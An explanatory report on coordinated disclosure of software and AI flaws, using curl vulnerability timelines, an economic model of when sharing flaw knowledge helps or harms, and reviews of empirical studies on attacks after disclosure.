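# Coordinated flaw disclosure and the partial rivalry of knowledge about AI weaknesses

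## What a flaw disclosure is and who takes part

Flaw disclosure is the practice of telling others about a weakness in a product so that someone can repair it or guard against it. The practice developed around software, and most of its rules deal with vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to read data, alter them or disable the system. AI models have vulnerabilities too, but they also have faults that involve no attacker, such as bias. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a reporting process for both, which they called flaws, and other researchers have since built on the idea.

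One flaw usually leads to several disclosures. *Economics of vulnerability disclosure* (Silfversten, Phillips and colleagues, 2018), a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, follows the international standards and treats a disclosure as any act of informing a party that did not already seem to know about the flaw. A researcher's message to a manufacturer is one disclosure, and the manufacturer's public notice weeks later is another.

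### The finder's choice

The finder is whoever identifies the weakness. At that point nobody else need know of it, and the finder decides who will.

Some finders tell no one about a flaw. The usual reason, given in *Disclosure Choices*, a page from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, is that they hope malicious people will never find it. Others have signed non-disclosure agreements. Governments sometimes keep quiet so that they can use a vulnerability for spying or attacks. It is hard to judge whether silence protects anyone, because undisclosed vulnerabilities stay hidden. One that became public was EternalBlue, which Silfversten and colleagues treat as a case of non-disclosure. The WannaCry and NotPetya ransomware attacks exploited it.

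A finder who wants a flaw fixed normally reports it to the supplier, the organisation that made or maintains the product (called the "vendor" in much of the literature). The supplier may then fix the flaw and tell only its own customers. This can work if the supplier knows every customer, but it fails for free software that anyone can copy.

Sometimes the supplier does not answer, or a dozen suppliers have built the same faulty component into their products. A coordinator can then help by passing reports between finders and all affected suppliers. CERT/CC is one such body, and Finland and Japan have others.

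The finder can also sell the vulnerability. Many suppliers pay a bug bounty, a reward for each valid report, so the finder is paid for helping the supplier fix the flaw. Brokers look for buyers in return for a commission, usually sell to the highest bidder, and deal mostly with government agencies. They prefer zero-days, vulnerabilities for which nobody has publicly released a fix. There is also a black market with anonymous buyers, where prices can exceed any bounty.

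Last, the finder can publish. Full disclosure means publishing all details at once, whether or not a fix exists, and often includes an exploit, a working way to use the vulnerability. A finder or supplier can also publish only part of what they know. In October 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free program and code library for transferring data, announced a week before a release that it would fix a serious vulnerability (Stenberg 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). He withheld every detail of the vulnerability until the fix was out, which let operators plan an urgent update and gave attackers little to work with.

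### From secrecy to a compromise

People once argued over these options. Suppliers had reasons to prefer secrecy, which protected their trade secrets and spared them bad press. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosure by passing on reports since it began in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*, but a private report gave a slow supplier little reason to hurry. The full-disclosure movement responded by publishing everything on public mailing lists such as BugTraq and Full Disclosure. Its supporters argued that people who know of a weakness can defend themselves, choose better products and press the supplier to act, and that other researchers can check the claim. But attackers could read the same lists. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* points out that a public warning without a remedy can give them the advantage. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) borrows from both approaches.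 The finder reports privately to those who can fix the vulnerability, and publication follows after they have had time to do so. Such practices go back about thirty years, according to Cattell and colleagues. By 2024, they note, American rules required civilian government agencies and medical device companies to have disclosure policies, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act extended the duty to software manufacturers. Full disclosure is still practised, and many open-source projects discuss security problems publicly so that more people can examine the repair.

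### The life of one vulnerability

An older curl case has dates for nearly every step. On 30 September 2023, Jay Satiro reported a memory error in the code curl uses to connect through a SOCKS5 proxy, a type of intermediate server. Under some conditions, curl wrote more data into a block of memory than the block could hold, an error that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. The project's official notice, *SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow* (2023), lists every release of the curl library from 7.69.0 to 8.3.0 as affected.

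A report of this kind reaches the curl project through HackerOne, a website that handles vulnerability reports. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the project handles it. Only the reporter and the security team, seven maintainers at the time of writing, can see the report. Someone answers within an hour on average, and the team then tests the claim, which may take days. Only a small fraction of reports describe a security problem. For those, the team and the reporter settle on one of four grades of severity and draft a patch, a change to the software that removes the weakness. Drafting it also shows them whether they have understood the fault. In 2023 Satiro wrote the patch himself. The project graded the vulnerability "high", its second-highest grade, and he received 4,660 dollars, the largest bounty for a curl bug at that point, according to *How I made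 a heap overflow in curl* (2023), a post on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se.

Many Linux machines get curl from a distributor, a company or volunteer group that assembles an operating system from thousands of separate programs. On 3 October 2023, Stenberg alerted a private mailing list for distributors to a flaw in curl (Stenberg, *CVE-2023-38545 curl SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow*, 2023). The list served as a coordinator, since one message reached many affected suppliers. One of them, Red Hat, opened its own record, *CVE-2023-38545 curl* (2023), about seven hours later. The number in both titles comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that the American organisation MITRE manages.

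On 11 October, eleven days after Satiro's report, the project released the repaired version, curl 8.4.0, and published its notice. Soon after publication, the security researcher RyotaK told the project of a second way to misuse the same mistake, and the project added it to the notice. This slightly supports the full-disclosure camp, which had always held that outsiders can only check what they can read.

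A patch protects nobody until the operator, the person or organisation that runs the affected system, installs it. The user depends on the system but may never have heard of curl. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation. In this case it was long for some people, and any attacker could read the notice throughout. Apple (2024) delivered curl 8.4.0 to macOS Ventura, one version of its computer operating system, on 22 January 2024, 103 days after the release, and each owner still had to install Apple's update.

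Less serious vulnerabilities go through the same steps at a slower pace. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) describes another memory error, rated low severity. Stephan Zeisberg reported it on 5 August 2026, and curl released the fix and the notice together 28 days later. The timeline lists no early warning to distributors. Debian's tracker entry, *CVE-2026-18924*, still listed two stable releases as vulnerable when Debian's development branch already had a trial version of the next curl.

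Some operators cannot install a fix themselves. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg recounts a meeting with a large American power company whose scanner had found an outdated copy of the curl library on a Windows machine. The company asked him to update it, but he could not, because another application had installed the copy and only that application's maker could safely replace it. Several firms may thus stand between an operator and the developer of the faulty code, and that developer may have no way to update the operator's machine.

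A vulnerability can also be hard to turn into a working exploit. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, writes that someone had proved the serious vulnerability curl fixed in October 2026 could let an attacker run their own code on the victim's machine, but only after a long run of bad luck. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, writes that the finder's report included everything needed to reproduce the problem.

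Finders now include AI models and firms that use AI. SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug* credits six of the 18 to AISLE, a firm that uses AI to search code; one of the six dated from March 2001. daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports a single find by Anthropic's model Mythos. More findings mean more work for the people who receive the reports. The curl maintainers took no vulnerability reports in July 2026 because handling them had crowded out everything else they wanted to do, so most finders could not tell the supplier about a flaw that month. The October release fixed two dozen vulnerabilities, and two days later the team had confirmed five more.

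### Flaws, hazards and incidents in AI

A flaw is a condition or behaviour of a system that allows a breach of its stated or implied safety, security or other policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly these terms. The wording is close to CERT/CC's definition of a software vulnerability, which covers only security policy. Suppose a developer claims that its model treats all demographic groups alike, and an independent auditor agrees, but someone later finds that the model is biased against a group the auditor never examined. Cattell and colleagues use this example to show that people need to hear about such flaws, because members of the group should change how they rely on the model and the developer should have a chance to correct it. The bias is a flaw but not a vulnerability, since no attacker is involved and the system's data are as confidential and intact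 as before.

Safety engineers call a condition that may lead to harm a hazard. A chatbot for patients that sometimes states the wrong dose of a common medicine is a hazard, even if every reader so far has noticed the error. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, such as a patient following the chatbot's advice and falling ill. Neither example involves an attacker. Longpre and colleagues give hazard and vulnerability the same definition and distinguish them only by profession, with security specialists using vulnerability. The narrower sense of vulnerability, which involves an attacker, is more useful here because disclosure rules for software assume that somebody is waiting to misuse the information.

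Cattell and colleagues define a flaw differently, as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. What counts as a flaw therefore depends heavily on what the developer has written down, and if the developer documents little, a finder has little to hold it to. A definition that includes implied policies avoids this problem but leads to more argument about what the policy was.

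Not every mistake counts as a flaw. People expect a spam filter to miss a message occasionally, so a report of one missed message helps nobody, but a simple, repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting. It is not settled whether such a method is also a vulnerability. For example, MITRE gave a CVE number to a weakness in one company's email filter, but a way to fool another company's malware detector received a CERT/CC note and no CVE number.

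### Hosted and open-weight models

Companies build general-purpose AI models into many products. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families and versions, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' software. A finder who sees odd behaviour in one of these products may not know which company caused it.

The developer of a hosted model runs it on its own computers, and customers send it requests. Because the supplier is also the operator, it can change the model for everyone at once, and the patch gap may shrink to almost nothing. But Cattell and colleagues observe that users of such services often cannot tell which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a flaw after it is repaired.

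The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Each person who does so becomes an operator. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall copies already downloaded, so an attacker can keep using an old one.

### Rival and excludable goods

Two terms from economics describe what passes between these parties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. A sandwich is rival, but its recipe is non-rival because any number of cooks can follow it. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it. A cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket, but a town cannot light its streets only for those who paid. A good can have either property without the other. Fish in the open sea are rival because a fish caught by one boat is lost to the rest, but they are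 not excludable because no boat can keep the others away. A film in a half-empty cinema is excludable but non-rival, because one more viewer leaves no less for the others.

Knowledge of a flaw is easy to copy. It is excludable while the finder keeps it secret, and much less so after the first disclosure. Silfversten and colleagues note that a black-market seller who has taken one customer's money can sell the same vulnerability to the next. Such knowledge is also non-rival by the usual test, but it loses protective value when would-be attackers gain it before the flaw is fixed. This report calls that property partial rivalry.

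## In what sense knowledge of a flaw is rival

Most economists would not call knowledge of a flaw rival. Their usual test goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described goods that people enjoy in common because one person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes him and lists scientific ideas among its examples.

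The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property of knowledge in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). His main example is the design for a new product, such as a disk drive. Engineers may need 10,000 hours to produce the design, but any number of factories can then use it, and a copy costs almost nothing by comparison. By contrast, teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, and someone who can add can work in only one place at a time.

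Knowledge of a flaw is like a design in that many people can use it at once. A finder may take weeks to discover the flaw, but a thousand system administrators can then act on the same report simultaneously.

The standard view also implies that knowledge should be shared. P2P Foundation's *Knowledge as a Global Public Good* reproduces the economist Joseph Stiglitz's argument that excluding people from knowledge is undesirable even where it is possible, because sharing it with one more person costs nothing. James Buchanan's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* says that excluding anyone from a pure public good is inefficient once the good exists. If this held for flaws, finders should always publish everything immediately.

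### How attackers change the result

The case against that advice has four steps:

1. People who know of a flaw can protect systems by repairing the software, switching off the faulty part or watching for break-ins.
2. People who want to break in can use the same knowledge to attack systems that nobody has protected yet.
3. Their attacks harm everyone who still depends on those systems.
4. So the knowledge protects people less once would-be attackers have it than it did while only defenders had it.

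Few people dispute the first two steps. A London School of Economics article describes the same tension, and *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure made attacks spread faster.

The conclusion does not hold for every defender. If a firm has already switched off the faulty feature when attackers learn of the flaw, the firm's knowledge becomes more valuable to it, because without that knowledge it would now be open to attack. The loss falls on defenders who cannot act yet, and above all on the supplier. A supplier that learns of a flaw before any attacker does can write and deliver a fix before anyone is hurt. If attackers learn of the flaw the next day, the supplier can still write the fix just as quickly, but attackers may break into some of its customers' machines before it arrives. The supplier knows as much as before but has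 lost its head start, which attackers and defenders cannot both have, even if they know all the same facts.

### Whether this is only an externality

An economist could accept all of this and still say that the knowledge is non-rival. An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who took no part in it, such as the smoke that a factory's neighbours breathe. On this view, when a finder sells a flaw to a criminal, the harm to the owner of an unfixed computer is a negative externality of the sale, but the information itself remains non-rival, just as a recipe for poison does when somebody uses it.

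*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of Bostrom's types fit flaws closely. The details of an exploit are a data hazard, because the specific data are dangerous. The mere fact that a certain kind of attack is possible can be an idea hazard, since a skilled person may be able to work out the rest. Drawing attention to information that is already public creates an attention hazard. An adversary has many ways to do harm and must search for a good one, so a defender's list of its own worst weaknesses saves the adversary time. All of these can add to an enemy hazard, the risk that an enemy grows stronger by learning something.

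The answer to the objection depends partly on how rivalry is defined. Romer calls rivalry "a purely technological attribute", and if he is right it cannot depend on what a reader intends to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is less strict and treats rivalry as partly dependent on context and taste. Its examples include a film in a cinema, which can become rival if one viewer blocks another's view, and a lighthouse, which serves one ship as well as another until the sea becomes congested.

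Congestion can make a good partly rival because its users impose externalities on one another. Each extra ship hinders the other ships using the same lighthouse. Some of the harm from a leaked flaw works this way, because it falls on the supplier and on operators who know about the flaw and are waiting for a fix, all of whom use the same knowledge. The rest falls on people who have never heard of the flaw, and "externality" describes that harm better than "rivalry".

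The objection is therefore right that the information itself is not rival, since an attacker who reads a report removes nothing from it. But the report's protective value does fall, and "partial rivalry" is a useful name for that loss because it points to two things that the other terms leave open. First, letting in another reader may cause harm, so it can be efficient to keep some people out, and the usual advice about sharing no longer follows. Second, that harm can end. Knowledge of a software flaw stops being dangerous once nobody runs the faulty version, whereas the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, one of Bostrom's examples of a data hazard, may stay dangerous indefinitely. Bostrom also sets out only to catalogue harms and does not weigh them against the benefits of information, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

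The word "rival" can mislead as well. With an ordinary rival good, such as fish, it matters how many people take some, but with knowledge of a flaw it matters much more who has it. Ten more administrators can learn of the flaw and keep it secret without reducing the defenders' head start, while a single criminal can destroy most of it. The word may also obscure the fact that defenders can lose far more than attackers gain. For example, a thief may earn a few hundred dollars from a break-in that costs its victim many thousands.

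### The net gain from telling one more party

Someone who holds knowledge of a flaw has to decide, party by party, whom to tell. The net gain from telling one more party can be written as

G = B − (u × p × H)

where

- G is the net gain, in money;
- B is the protection that the party adds, meaning the losses it would prevent by repairing or shielding systems;
- u is the share of all systems that are still unfixed after the party has acted;
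- p is the increase in the chance that attackers get the flaw, either because the party exploits it or because the party lets it leak;
- H is the loss that attackers would cause if every system were unfixed.

The product u × p × H measures the partial rivalry in money. If any of the three is zero, the knowledge behaves like an ordinary non-rival good and there is no reason to keep it from anyone. A system counts as fixed here if its operator has made the flaw harmless in any way, such as by switching off a feature.

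The effect of disclosing a flaw depends heavily on who learns of it. A supplier usually adds a great deal of protection because it can write the repair that everyone else needs, and p is small if the supplier is careful. A criminal buyer adds no protection, and p may be close to 1. A public notice can have both a large B and a large p. Telling an honest party can also raise p, since an employee may talk or a thief may read the company's email.

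### An example with 10,000 installations

Suppose that a program with a serious vulnerability runs on 10,000 machines (all numbers in this example are invented). Attackers who have an exploit break into one in ten of the unfixed machines, and each break-in costs 5,000 dollars. If every machine were unfixed, the total loss H would be 10,000 × 1/10 × 5,000, or 5 million dollars.

The finder is considering warning a hosting company that runs 100 of the machines. There is a 20 per cent chance that attackers will discover the vulnerability on their own. If they do, the company can expect ten break-ins, costing 50,000 dollars in total. A warning lets the company switch off the faulty feature at once, so B, the expected loss that the warning prevents, is 20 per cent of 50,000, or 10,000 dollars. The warning also raises the chance that attackers get the vulnerability by one percentage point, so p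 is 0.01.

The table shows what the warning is worth at four moments. In the first three, the company's own 100 machines are among those still unfixed.

| Stage | Machines unfixed before the warning | Protection added (dollars) | Expected loss from a leak (dollars) | Net gain (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a fix exists | 10,000 | 10,000 | 49,500 | −39,500 |
| Half the machines have the fix | 5,000 | 10,000 | 24,500 | −14,500 |
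| Nearly all have the fix | 400 | 10,000 | 1,500 | +8,500 |
| All have the fix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the company protects its own 100 machines, leaving 9,900 exposed to a leak. The share u is 0.99, so the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.01 × 5 million, or 49,500 dollars. The company, the warning and the risk of a leak are the same in the next two rows, but the expected loss is smaller because a leak would affect fewer machines. The expected loss equals the benefit of warning the company when 2,000 machines outside it remain unfixed. If fewer remain, the finder should tell the company.

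Knowledge of a flaw becomes a non-rival good in Samuelson's full sense once every machine has the fix. A warning then neither protects nor endangers anyone. The knowledge is still useful to programmers who want to avoid the same mistake, and they can all study it without harming each other.

In reality the other quantities would change too. A published fix shows attackers which lines of code to examine, so they become more likely to work out the vulnerability on their own. A warning is then more valuable and a leak would reveal less, so the benefit of warning outweighs the risk of a leak earlier than the table shows. According to PentesterLab (2026), a security-training firm, some maintainers have mixed security fixes with unrelated changes so that outsiders would take longer to understand them. The maintainers wanted to give defenders more time, though they did not expect to hide the vulnerability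 forever.

Each extra confidant may be harmless on average and still add a small risk of a leak. If the finder told fifty companies, and each had an independent one per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 per cent.

### Four hard cases

If it is certain that attackers already know about a flaw, they learn nothing from a leak. In the example, p falls to zero, and the warning is worth the full 50,000 dollars to the hosting company even though no machine has a fix. The knowledge is no longer rival because nobody has a head start that sharing could take away.

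But a spy agency may know of a vulnerability and use it against a few targets while thousands of ordinary criminals don't know about it. Suppose that a leak would bring in a second group and double the number of break-ins. The leak's expected cost before any fix is then 49,500 dollars again, which nearly cancels the benefit of the warning. The finder therefore has to judge whether the people who already know could do most of the damage, and evidence of one attack is not enough to tell.

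Sometimes users can protect themselves as soon as they hear of a flaw, for instance by switching off a feature they rarely need. A public notice then works as a kind of fix, but it also reveals the flaw to every attacker, so the result depends on how many users respond.

Let r be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, and assume that users do nothing until they hear of it. Without a notice, the expected loss is r × H. With a notice, attackers certainly have the flaw, but they can only reach the share u of systems whose operators did not respond, so the loss is u × H. The net gain from publishing is the difference:

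G = (r − u) × H

Publication is therefore better when u, the share of systems left exposed, is smaller than r, the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway. In the example, r is 20 per cent. If 9,000 of the 10,000 machines are safe soon after the notice, u is 10 per cent and publication saves 500,000 dollars on average. If only 7,000 are safe, u is 30 per cent and publication costs 500,000 dollars on average. Even an easy precaution justifies a public warning only if enough people hear of it and take it before attackers act.

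The biased model that Cattell and colleagues described, which treats one group worse than its developer claims, has no obvious attacker. Once members of the group know about the bias, they can rely on the model less, and a million of them can do so without reducing the benefit to any one of them. Since p × H is zero, the knowledge is not rival at all. The developer may lose sales if the news spreads, but those losses do not belong in the formula because they do not reduce anyone's protection.

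This could change if somebody found a way to profit from the bias. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications too generously when they contain a certain phrase. Knowing this would help the bank correct the model, but it would also help applicants cheat. So whether knowledge of a bias is rival depends on the particular bias.

Some flaws in hardware, and perhaps some in AI models, cannot be fully repaired, so the share u stays high and the rivalry does not fade as it usually does. At first sight, this is the strongest case for permanent secrecy.

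However, secrecy has to last much longer when there will never be a fix. In that case, r is the chance that attackers find the flaw at any time while people still use the product, rather than within the three weeks before a fix. If that chance were 20 per cent a year, it would reach about 67 per cent over five years. By the rule for public notices, publication would then be better if more than a third of the systems could be shielded or withdrawn. If nobody can do either, the formula implies that silence is better, since a notice would help only attackers. But it leaves out buyers who could have chosen another product, and the pressure that publication puts on the supplier to replace the faulty one.

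### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

The law professor Peter Swire, formerly the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, worked on a broader version of this problem in the early 2000s. In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he tried to reconcile the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the American military's Second World War slogan that loose lips sink ships. Swire separates how much a disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders. Each can be low or high, which gives four situations.

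| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

An army that reveals the position of its minefield helps the enemy and gains almost nothing, since its own soldiers can learn it through the chain of command. People who publish a program's source code hope for the opposite, assuming that attackers will learn little, that outside experts will improve the design, and that the improvements will reach everyone who uses the program. Swire argues that any of these assumptions can fail. The last assumption failed for the American power company, which had an outdated copy of curl that only another supplier could replace.

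Swire's two effects correspond roughly to the two sides of the formula, but he gives no numbers, and his boxes do not show change over time. A serious vulnerability in common software usually starts in the information-sharing box, because disclosure would greatly help both attackers and defenders, and it moves to the public-domain box as operators install the fix.

His explanation of why computers differ from forts is more original. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the work, Swire (2001) describes a pit on a garden path, covered with leaves and with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who survives will walk round it next time and may tell others, perhaps by posting its location on the internet. The owner can fill in the pit and dig another between attacks, so that each visit is like the first.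 A hidden camera stays useful for longer because a trespasser may never learn that it is there.

Attackers can usually test software as often as they like. They can buy a copy of a program, test it at home thousands of times, and tell each other what they learned. Every copy has the same flaw until somebody changes the program, so what attackers learn from one attempt still applies to the next. Secrecy about a flaw in mass-market software is therefore weaker than secrecy about a minefield, and it becomes weaker as time passes.

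Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when an organisation has many outside users, cannot reach only the friendly ones and cannot order them to install a defence. Widely used software usually meets all three conditions.

The security specialist Adam Shostack doubted that anyone can estimate the model's inputs reliably. His *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) argues that it is harder than Swire thought to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack, and that people who guess too low will make bad decisions. The same is true of p and r in the formula.

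He also disputed Swire's comparison with financial markets. Under the strong form of the efficient-markets hypothesis, share prices already reflect all information, public or not, so a new announcement changes nothing. Swire had suggested that open-source advocates similarly assume attackers already know everything relevant. Shostack replied that attackers only have to know enough for the claim to hold. He described information moving through a public market, a restricted one in which official groups share warnings, and an underground one, and noted that outsiders can hardly tell how well the underground market works. Swire accepted part of this in a comment on the post, writing that there is less reason not to disclose if attackers need only adequate information and can work out the rest by repeated attempts.

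Another critic, David Byrden, thought the choice between silence and disclosure was too crude. He pointed out that supporters of disclosure do not want to disclose everything, in a message passed on by Farber (2004) in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*. In the formula, each version of a message has its own B and p. Stenberg's advance notice for curl, which withheld every detail, may have combined a fairly large B with a small p. The remaining risk of such a notice is an attention hazard, because attackers may start to examine the program more closely.

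### Why secrecy is a poor basis for security

*Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), partly explains how keeping a flaw secret can have value even if good security should not depend on secrets. It traces the slogan about obscurity to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography that the safety of a code should depend only on a secret key and never on a secret method. People can use a different key in each place, so losing one does limited damage, and they can calculate how long an attacker would need to guess a random key. Neither is true of a method. An army that sends a troopship across an ocean still has to keep the route secret, because it has no better choice.

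By these standards a flaw is a bad secret. It is the same on every machine, so one leak endangers them all, and nobody can calculate how long an attacker will take to find it. A supplier that plans to keep a flaw secret forever is relying on the kind of secret that Kerckhoffs warned against. If the supplier keeps quiet for only three weeks while it writes a fix, the secret is still a poor one, but it has to last only until the fix is ready, just as the army has to keep its secret only until the troopship arrives.

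The supplier has other reasons to keep quiet. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a summary of a later article by Swire, distinguishes security motives for secrecy from competitive ones. In his 2001 draft, Swire argued that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and that government agencies do the same because they face no market test. Bostrom takes the dangers of information seriously but warns that policies to restrict it have often served special interests. Whoever estimates the danger of a leak may therefore gain from a high estimate. Customers who hear that a flaw is too dangerous to discuss cannot easily tell whether the supplier is protecting them or itself.

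## What attackers and vendors do after a flaw becomes public

Researchers can check a supplier's claim that publishing a flaw would be dangerous by counting attacks before and after publication. They can also measure whether publication makes suppliers release patches sooner. Researchers have studied both effects in software since the early 2000s, almost always without an experiment. Finders decide when to publish, so flaws published early may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being easier to exploit or having a supplier that ignored a private report.

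### Attacks on 14 decoy computers

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used data from honeypots, computers set up only to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so attacks are easy to identify. Using network traffic from 14 honeypots, recorded in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, they counted attempts to exploit each of 328 vulnerabilities chosen at random from a public catalogue.

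In each period a vulnerability was secret, published without a patch, or patched. The researchers expected publication to attract attackers at first and then to make attacks less rewarding as users took precautions. They also expected a patch to have mixed effects, because it protects the people who install it but shows everyone else where the weakness was. They analysed the counts in three ways, and the table gives the estimated change in attacks per honeypot per day.

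| Analysis | Publishing without a patch | Patching a published vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each group's average from period to period | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Regression comparing each vulnerability with itself | +0.11 | +0.17 |
| Regression that also allows for time since publication and patching | Sharp rise, then slow decline | About −31 |

All three analyses suggest that publication increases attacks, but they differ on whether a patch for a known vulnerability reduces them. The top row also seems to contain a sign error. The average for published vulnerabilities fell from 2.24 attacks a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the paper's table records this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign shrinks the effect of publication from 0.74 to about 0.25 and eliminates the benefit of a patch. The figure of 31 is also hard to believe, because published vulnerabilities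 without a patch attracted an average of only 0.45 attacks per honeypot per day.

Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities, so a few heavily attacked ones could shift every average. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and they record attempts rather than losses. An increase in attempts may do little damage if most users have already installed the patch.

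Arora and colleagues also report that the first attack came an average of 40 days after a vulnerability became public without a patch, but only 16 days after when the patch came out at the same time. This fits the idea that attackers learn from patches, which would also explain why, in the third analysis, attacks jumped when a supplier patched a vulnerability that had been secret until that day.

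### Earlier attacks, but a similar total

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham used far more data in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They studied 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for known patterns of attack. They compared vulnerabilities that finders had published immediately with those that finders had first reported privately.

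Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, made attacks spread faster and exposed more of the firms to them. But the attacks also ended sooner, and their total number was about the same. Writing for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that the attacks ended sooner because firms had put countermeasures in place earlier, since attackers drop a vulnerability when it stops working. For this reason, they do not conclude that private reporting is better.

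Their explanation is plausible, but alerts do not show who installed what. Attackers might also stop early because they have taken over most of the machines they can reach. Arora and colleagues think an attacker plausibly gains less from a computer that a rival already controls, but they leave this effect out of their model.

A similar number of attacks can also do more harm if they come earlier. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts on randomly chosen machines (these numbers are invented). In the first weeks, when 80 per cent of machines are still unfixed, about 800 attempts would reach a vulnerable machine, compared with about 300 months later, when 30 per cent are unfixed. Full disclosure would have to speed up repairs a great deal to offset the harm from earlier attacks. It might do so for some firms and not for others, and Ransbotham and Mitra warn that poorer and less sophisticated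 groups may bear more of the damage. They add that publication may help defenders less when they are already overburdened. The curl maintainers were in that position in July 2026.

The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned vulnerabilities to the two groups at random. A finder might publish a flaw immediately because it is simple and others will soon notice it, and attackers would probably have exploited such a flaw early anyway. The firms may also be unusual, since companies that run intrusion detection systems probably patch faster than others.

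### Few victims before publication, many after

Attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability long before anyone publishes it. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched for such cases in records from the security company Symantec. The records logged programs that consenting customers had downloaded on 11 million computers. Bilge and Dumitras listed the malicious files that exploited publicly known vulnerabilities, then searched the old logs for each file's first appearance. They counted a zero-day attack when a file appeared before the vulnerability it exploited became public.

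*Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before publication between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously identified 11 of them as zero-days. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before publication, with a median of eight months. Dumitraș calls these durations lower bounds because the logs may have missed earlier attacks.

For 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities, the secret attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After publication, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files also grew enormously. Bilge and Dumitras think criminals were copying exploits that had already worked. If so, publishing a flaw can do great harm even when a few attackers already know about it.

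The size of the increase is uncertain because Bilge and Dumitras measured attacks differently before and after publication. Before publication, they counted downloads of files that Symantec later identified as malicious. Afterwards, they counted detections by Symantec's antivirus program, which can normally recognise an exploit only once the vulnerability is known. This change of method could easily explain a doubling, but hardly an increase of 100,000 times. The study also has no comparison group of similar vulnerabilities that stayed secret. People sometimes discover and publish a vulnerability because attacks on it are already growing, and those attacks might have kept growing without publication.

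The method also missed 24 of the 31 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years. Many of those it missed involved web attacks or malicious files that change form with each copy. The 18 cases are therefore a sample of the attacks that were easiest to trace.

### When exploit code comes before the patch

Kenna Security, a company that helps organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied what happens when exploit code is public before a patch exists.

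Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* covers 473 vulnerabilities published in 2019 that attackers had exploited by mid-2020, out of more than 18,000 published that year. A patch was available by the time of publication for over 80 per cent of the 473, but exploit code was also available by then for more than half. Organisations took about a month after a patch came out to fix half of their vulnerable machines. Attackers took about two and a half months to reach half of their peak activity.

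Whether the patch or the exploit appeared first made a large difference. Cyentia Institute's *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs; Are They MVPs Instead?* compares the spread of attacks with the progress of repairs over 15 months. When the patch came first, defenders were ahead for about eight of those months. When the exploit came first, attackers were ahead for 12, and the whole course of exploitation shifted 47 days earlier. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* calls this shift a "47-day advantage" for attackers, but the figure measures how much earlier attacks happened, not how long attackers were ahead.

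The Cyentia author had long disliked researchers who release exploits early, but he was not sure that the result proved him right. Security companies use public exploit code to write the signatures their products use to recognise attacks. If attackers were already exploiting a vulnerability unnoticed, releasing the code would reveal those attacks sooner. The records would then show exploitation starting 47 days earlier even if it had actually started no earlier, and the researchers who released the code would have helped defenders.

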